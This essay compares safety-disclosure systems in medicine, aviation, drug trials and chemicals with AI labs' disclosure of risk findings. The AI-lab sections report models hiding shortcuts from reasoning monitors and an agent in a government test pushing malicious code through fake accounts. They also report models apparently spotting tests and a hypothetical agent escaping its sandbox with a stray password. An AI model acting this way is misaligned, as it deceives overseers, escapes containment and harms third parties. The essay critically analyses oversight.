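Until 2001 the University of Michigan Health System usually passed an injured patient's claim to a defence lawyer, and a committee later advised whether to settle or go to trial. In July 2001 it began to admit fault and offer compensation whenever its investigation found an error. If it found none, it explained why and fought the claim. By February 2003 it had linked the programme to its safety work, and staff could report an injury instead of waiting for the patient to complain.

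*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) analysed 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. The first two rows of the table exclude the period when the health system was setting up the programme.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
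| Lawsuits per year | 38.7 | 17.0 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that ended in a payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |

The fall in total claims was statistically significant, but it came mainly from lawsuits. Claims that never reached court did not clearly decline. Some recent claims were still open, but even if all of them had become lawsuits, the later figure for lawsuits would have been 22.6 a year, still a large drop.

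The study had no comparison hospital. Michigan had limited some malpractice damages in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the study's later years. The health system's costs were about 39% below its own forecast, but a forecast is a weak substitute for a control group, and several of the researchers worked for the health system. The share of claims paid may have been lower because patients accepted an honest explanation, or because the hospital, which investigated itself, turned away some people it had harmed.

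The number of incidents that staff and others reported is a better measure of a chilling effect than the number of lawsuits. Reports rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, even though a report could now lead the hospital to admit fault, so openness with patients clearly did not stop people from reporting. The rise can't all be attributed to the programme, because reports had already climbed from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, and an "incident" could be any concern.

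Later results were less consistent. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, reports that a similar programme at the University of Illinois reduced claims by about 42% and lawsuits by 47%. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) used a better design, comparing four Massachusetts hospitals with similar ones that had no programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital did worse. The evidence supports the claim that hospitals can admit errors without paying more, but it is doubtful that they will save as much as Michigan did.

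Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology* cites an earlier Massachusetts study in which only 5% of 989 harmful events between 2013 and 2015 led to claims or lawsuits. When the disclosure programme led to compensation, the median payment was $75,000, against about $225,000 for patients nationwide who won malpractice suits. This comparison overstates how much the programme reduced payments, because people who sue and win have probably suffered worse injuries on average.

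An apology without an offer of money seems to work less well. Thirty-nine states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. McMichael and Van Horn, with the economist W. Kip Viscusi, examined eight years of claims against 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws made little difference to doctors who regularly performed surgery, but for other doctors they raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. This is probably because surgical patients already know that something may go wrong, whereas other patients may learn of an error only from the apology. Michigan also told patients about errors, but offered them money at the same time.

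Hospitals can disclose only the errors they find. A federal inspector general's report, summarised in ADvancing States' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had missed half of the harm that federal reviewers identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals also left some of the events they recorded uninvestigated. No one has shown that disclosure makes care safer, as experts warned in Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*.

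Few hospitals follow the model reliably, according to *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026). The US government now requires hospitals to state whether they have such a programme. Britain and Australia have gone further by creating a legal duty of candour. Benjamin and Gallagher see benefits in the Australian law but worry that a mandate can turn disclosure into a formality.

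### Pilots who report to NASA instead of the regulator

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

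NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the reporting system that followed. Since April 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system but does not run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

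The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules for these reports. NASA removes anything that could identify the reporter, then returns the time-stamped part of the form with the person's name on it and keeps no copy. It tells the FAA about urgent hazards without giving names. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA forwards with names attached.

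The immunity is narrower than it sounds. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule. It will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate, however, as long as four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
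- The pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of the event, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The deadline rewards people for reporting before they know whether anyone else noticed.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It says the reports contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Because they are voluntary, a rise in their number may show greater willingness to report rather than greater danger.

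On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The collision exposed a more serious weakness. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA. She told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) that pilots using a related reporting programme had described 85 close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. NASA's system held reports of others.

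In addition to pilots' accounts, the FAA had tracking data that showed helicopters and aeroplanes passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. Software flagged 874 events around the airport as risky between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules, classified none of them as a near collision. Some control tower staff had identified the place where the aircraft later collided as dangerous and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but they met resistance within the FAA.

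The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had neither analysed the data properly nor acted in time. Helicopter operators, who could have used the warnings, were largely unaware that their flights were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

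### Drug companies and the trials nobody saw

A drug company can mislead doctors without falsifying anything if it publishes only its favourable trials. In 2004 a Canadian medical journal reported on a leaked 1998 memo about the antidepressant Paxil. Trials had failed to show that the drug worked for depressed teenagers, and the memo advised managing the release of the results to limit the commercial damage. New York's attorney general sued the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, that June. The company denied wrongdoing but settled within three months for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

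Leading medical journals then announced they would publish only trials whose sponsors had registered them at the start. In 2007 Congress passed a similar requirement. Sponsors of most drug trials beyond the earliest stage must list them on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and generally post the results within a year of collecting the main data.

Registration is the cleverer half of this law because the public learns that a trial exists before anyone knows the results. If the results never appear, outsiders can see that they are missing. By contrast, people outside Facebook could not ask about Project Mercury, its halted experiment on quitting social media, because they did not know it existed. A register also shows which products have been tested. In Ronald Dye's model, silence protects companies because buyers can't tell an untested product from one with a hidden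 bad result.

Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito led a 2020 *Lancet* study of 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted about 41% of them on time and about 64% at all. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government imposed none in the first 13 years. Still, DeVito could count the missing results only because the register listed the trials.

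### DuPont and the duty to report chemical risks

Since 1976, American chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981, the company found from blood tests that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. The EPA learned of this about 20 years later from a lawyer who was suing DuPont over pollution near the plant.

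In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of breaking the reporting rule. DuPont argued that it had not been obliged to report, and settled the next year without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA said the penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, but the $16.5 million total was less than a thousandth of DuPont's annual sales. A company that expected to keep such a finding quiet for two decades and then pay so little would have had a weak financial reason to report it.

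The rule leaves the company to judge whether a risk is substantial. It also covers only information the company has, which gives a cautious manager a reason not to test for risks.

An amnesty brought better results. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to search their old files and report anything they should have sent earlier, in return for fixed, capped penalties. It received thousands of overdue reports. The response shows that many companies had ignored or misunderstood their duty to report, and that many would comply once they knew how much a late report would cost them.

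### When a company reveals its own bad news first

Psychologists and communication researchers use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging information about yourself before someone else does. In experiments published in 1993, Kipling Williams and two colleagues gave mock jurors different versions of the same trial. In one version the opposing side revealed a damaging fact, in another the side it hurt revealed it first, and in a third nobody mentioned it. Jurors were kinder to a side when it revealed the fact itself than when its opponent did.

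The tactic can fail if people realise it is a tactic. In a later mock trial, the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors what the other side was doing. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) tested the idea on a company's announcement of a crisis and found that it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message aimed to persuade them. An AI or tobacco company would struggle to meet that condition, because its critics will point out its motives within hours. Culture may also matter. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the tactic may not be equally effective everywhere.

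Detail helps, but companies often hesitate to give it before they know all the facts. They can still explain how they discovered the problem and why they are disclosing it. In recent experiments on confessions by figures such as doctors and politicians, this kind of explanation made the confession more credible, even without an offer to put things right. It also made the person seem more trustworthy, though not more competent.

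A partial confession is risky because people may treat it as evidence of concealment if more documents come out later. Sam Altman's apology for OpenAI's exit agreements looked worse once Vox published documents with his signature. He was also responding to a news story, so he had already lost the chance to disclose the problem first.

These experiments compare disclosing a finding first with being exposed, but a manager can also say nothing and hope the finding stays hidden. Suppose publishing a finding costs a company $10 million and exposure would cost $50 million. Publishing is then cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. Below that, the company needs another reason to publish, such as a rule that requires it.

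### What the better systems share

The four systems suggest four useful features, though none of the systems has them all: a duty to look for harm, someone to receive reports who is independent of the people whose conduct is in question, protection for those who report promptly, and a penalty for failing to report.

| System | Duty to look | Who receives the finding | Protection for prompt reporting | Penalty for silence |
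|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's hospitals | The hospital investigates reported injuries | The patient | No legal immunity, but fewer lawsuits in practice | The patient may sue |
| Aviation reports | None for the person reporting | NASA | No fine or suspension for most honest mistakes | The pilot loses that protection |
| Drug trials | Companies need trials to win approval | A public register | None | Large daily fines, rarely a real threat |
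| Chemical risks | None under the reporting rule | The EPA, which also punishes | Capped penalties during the 1990s amnesty | Fines, possibly decades late |

Protection and penalties work best together. Pilots have a reason to report within ten days because the FAA may punish them if they don't, and chemical companies disclosed their findings when the EPA offered a smaller penalty than they feared. The apology laws protected doctors without requiring them to do anything, and lawsuits did not fall. The law on drug trials has the opposite problem, because it set a severe penalty that officials did not impose.

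People are more willing to report problems to an independent body, but that body may lack the power to fix them. NASA can warn the FAA about a dangerous route but can't close it. Before the Washington collision, reports and tracking data had both shown the danger, but the FAA changed too little. A rule requiring the FAA to say publicly, by a fixed date, what it would do about each serious warning or why it would do nothing would have exposed that failure while there was still time to move the helicopters.

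## How AI labs can disclose risks before they leak

By late 2026 the largest AI companies had a legal duty to report some dangers, and a few published more than the law required. The duties mostly covered safety plans, new models and serious accidents. Companies could still largely decide whether to disclose bad results from tests in which nobody got hurt, a very common kind of internal risk finding.

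### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025) calls it the first US law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models) and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They have 15 days to report an incident, according to BillTrack50, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

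The law defines an incident narrowly. Apart from deaths, injuries and actual catastrophes, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, so most bad test results do not have to be reported. Incident reports and assessments of models used only inside the company go to the state, but the public has no right to read them. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, but the final law does not require them.

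The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's fullest requirements. The law is stricter about honesty and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors, but not when they report to the press. Transformer points out that SB 1047 defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could report.

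New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models and notify the office of serious incidents, in some cases within two days. The public may see only a summary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Act's maximum fine is at least 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. In November 2025 the EU also launched a secure tool for AI whistleblowers,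 as Transformer reported.

The United States had no equivalent federal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act had some bipartisan support when he introduced it in May 2025. By December, Transformer wrote that new federal protections were unlikely to pass soon, because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

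Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment, the danger of models acting against people's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also admitted that one of its automatic misuse filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other awkward disclosures, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

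METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based partly on examples left out of the public version. Readers could learn this from the review even though they could not see the examples.

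Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Five days before the review came out, the company had announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff moved into its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company gave up its veto over what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it kept the right to require some redactions.

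Anthropic soon used that right. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

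The disagreement over that threshold is hard for outsiders to judge. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing that judgment on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

### Google's training error

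Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 13 October 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts, but also by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

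Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes figures on the model's use of shortcuts more than 90 pages in. According to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes on an AI forum, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts taken silently, without mentioning them in the reasoning, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, became about 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

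Google measured this in one small run that was not part of any model it sells, so the size of the effect in its products is uncertain. The disclosure still helped other companies, which could check their own training for the same mistake. Mowshowitz's list shows that Anthropic had also exposed its models' reasoning to pressure from grading. Google published the result without being forced to by a leak, but put it so deep in a long report that it was easy to miss.

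### One incident, two investigations

The third disclosure came from both a government tester and a company. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking skills. It contained the problem within about an hour and told the public a week later. AISI's *Incident Report* states that it ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet.

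In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the companies' safeguards against hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

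AISI and Anthropic each published a longer investigation on 23 October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

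Newer Claude models attacked less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two bodies disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models had become better at noticing tests. In the second case, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. A reader who had only one of the two investigations might never have learned of the disagreement.

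### Schedules, rates and timing

A fixed testing schedule makes it harder to hide a bad result, because outsiders notice when a report is missing. A company that tests and reports whenever it likes can hold back a bad result until a fix is ready or the news is busy. But models change quickly, and a fixed list of tests goes out of date. By August, for example, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become so easy that they no longer showed differences between its models. A sensible compromise is to fix the dates and leave researchers free to change the tests. The company could also register each important test before running it, as drug companies do with trials.

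The fake accounts showed what kind of deception a model might attempt, which no percentage could convey. But a single episode can't show how common the behaviour is, and even a rate can mislead if it combines unlike cases. AISI's overall rate was 8% (10 of 122 runs), but the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43) and about 1% for all the other models combined (one of 79). A company should publish each model's rate with the number of runs and the test conditions, and describe the worst episode separately.

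Fast disclosure can be incomplete. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into real systems during tests in three cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used a quick search because it wanted to tell the public soon. The search missed a fourth case, which staff found by chance in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Waiting for the larger scan would have given a complete account about six weeks later, but somebody might have leaked the first three cases by then. Anthropic was right to publish early, mainly because it corrected the record afterwards.

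Outside reviews take time too. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after Anthropic released it. A reviewer who starts while the company is still writing its report could publish comments the day the report comes out, as METR did in 2025.

### Who checks the redactions

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety evidence private. Anthropic says parts of it could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents for such reasons if they describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check whether the reasons are genuine.

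METR's work shows how the terms of access have developed. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let METR see drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could judge what readers were missing. In early 2026 four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but they could withdraw, and METR mentioned redactions only if they mattered to its conclusions. By November it could report both that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It would also help if reviewers could say whether each redaction was justified. A company would object that a reviewer might not recognise a trade secret, but it could publish its reply beside the reviewer's criticism.

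*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that even a good reviewer's verdict is not enough. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. Outside scientists therefore need the evidence to form their own views and to tell a competent evaluator from one that is friendly to the lab. She accepts that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible. Anthropic's November redactions fell well short of her standard, though METR's table at least showed readers what was missing.

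Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges objects most strongly to the close social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, which would probably disqualify an accounting firm from auditing Anthropic. METR also has only about 35 employees. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research, and Gyges traces some of its funding to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. A lesser objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

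METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to AI companies. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written about the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and the October review was just as critical. But a good record does not secure an evaluator's access. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord will be just as vulnerable if the companies can choose and dismiss them freely. A law could let companies propose a reviewer but require a regulator's consent to remove one.

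### What staff can say, and to whom

Most of the named insiders in AIWI's case studies raised their concerns inside the company first, so a working internal channel could prevent some leaks. SB 53 requires the largest developers to accept anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though a director accused of wrongdoing does not have to receive the report.

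If every complaint goes to the board, directors may not understand the technical ones, and managers may resent staff who go over their heads. A small safety office that reports directly to the board could filter out minor matters, as long as it is separate from the lawyers who defend the company. Transformer reports that AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, also wants companies to publish how often staff use the reporting channel and how each case ends. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to this. Companies could also publish the results of an anonymous survey on whether staff trust the channel, since staff who distrust it won't use it.

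Employees' contracts matter as much as reporting channels. SB 53 bars agreements that would stop covered employees from making protected reports, but a departing engineer could still sign away the right to criticise a company in public. Companies use non-disparagement terms to settle disputes privately, which is reasonable for complaints about pay or a bad manager, but the case for applying them to safety is much weaker. Confidentiality rules already protect trade secrets, and a company can answer unfair criticism with evidence.

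Staff can also check what the company tells the public, since the researchers who ran a test are the most likely to notice a missing qualification. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) was published with a review by two named employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, as well as one by METR. By contrast, some Facebook researchers complained bitterly when the company added critical notes to its leaked slides. Employees may hesitate to contradict their managers, and many own shares in the company, so their review can't replace an outsider's. Publishing their signed objections would still make it harder to soften a result unnoticed. Anthropic's August report also included a review by Claude, but a model's opinion of an assessment of Claude models is a poor substitute for review by staff or outsiders.

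### A worked example: unsafe behaviour in 3 of 100 runs

Suppose a company asks an unreleased agent to finish a programming task without leaving a sealed test environment. In 3 of 100 runs, the agent finds a stray password and uses it to get out, harming nobody. The company plans to release the model on day 45. The table shows three possible policies. The events and numbers are invented.

| Day | Silence | Selective disclosure | Full disclosure with an outside reviewer |
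|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manager calls the escapes a fluke and restricts access to the logs | Researchers record the escapes and start work on a fix | The company saves the logs and tells its board and the reviewer |
| 15 | Nobody repeats the test | After the fix, 20 new runs produce no escapes | 1,000 new runs produce 26 escapes, and researchers start work on a fix |
| 45 | The company releases the model without mentioning the escapes | The company reports "rare" unsafe behaviour, now fixed | The company reports 3 in 100 and 26 in 1,000 before the fix and 4 in 1,000 after it, with the reviewer's comments |
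| 60 | An employee leaks the first result | An employee leaks the number of runs behind the fix | An employee leaks the first result, which is already public |
| 90 | State officials ask whether the company misled the public | The company publishes the missing figures | The company and the reviewer publish the escape method and new test results |

The first 100 runs show that the problem is real, so the manager has no basis for calling it a fluke. But the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%, so a reporter who has only the leaked memo can't tell how serious the problem is. The 1,000 extra runs narrow the range to between about 1.7% and 3.8%.

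Selective disclosure fails when the results a company discloses are weak evidence that its fix worked. Suppose an agent escaped in 3% of test runs before a fix and in none of 20 runs afterward. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of seeing no escapes in those 20 runs would still be 0.97²⁰, or 54%. The company may sincerely believe that it has solved the problem, but an outside reviewer would probably notice the weak evidence before release.

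SB 53 would probably not require an incident report on day 15, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive the company. It would require a public report before the release on day 45. If the company left the escapes out of that report, the omission might be unlawfully misleading, depending on how relevant the escapes were to catastrophic risk, and the company and the state could dispute that for years.

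The table overstates the expected cost of staying silent because it assumes a leak. If 30 people know about the escapes, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking within 90 days, the chance of a leak is 26%. If only 10 people know, it is just under 10%. If publishing is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above 20%, as in the earlier example, it is cheaper for the company with 30 informed employees but not for the one with 10. A reporting duty with a substantial penalty gives both companies a reason to publish.

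### Security, lawsuits and rivals

Publishing a weakness can help attackers, but companies can usually disclose how often a failure occurs without revealing how it happens. In the example, readers learn on day 45 how often the agent escaped, but only on day 90 how it did so, when other companies have had time to check their systems. Software researchers already delay details in this way. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If even the rate would help an attacker, the reviewer could confirm this and the company could delay publishing it for a fixed period.

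AI labs have reason to fear that disclosing risks will expose them to lawsuits. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack after the company had disclosed it. But plaintiffs can obtain internal test results through discovery, and hiding those results can add a fraud claim to a negligence claim, as it did for the tobacco companies. Lawmakers could encourage disclosure by promising not to fine a company for a harmless test failure that it reports within 15 days, much as the FAA waives penalties for pilots who report honest mistakes. People who were harmed should still be able to sue. The law would also have to require a minimum amount of testing so that companies couldn't benefit from testing less.

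Anthropic's worry about helping rivals applies most to evidence on how AI speeds up its research, since describing what works could help a competitor do the same. It applies much less to failure rates, from which a competitor could learn little about how to build a better model. Cotra adds that AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing the methods privately is legally and socially difficult.

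A company that publishes alone may look more dangerous than a competitor that has tested less. Anthropic's openness about Mythos 5, for example, led to headlines about fake accounts and malicious code. The best remedy is to make every large developer run some of the same tests and publish the results on the same day. METR's pilot came close, assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, but a company that disliked the results could have pulled out. California could prevent that by amending SB 53 to add a short list of compulsory tests to the report that developers must already publish before each release.
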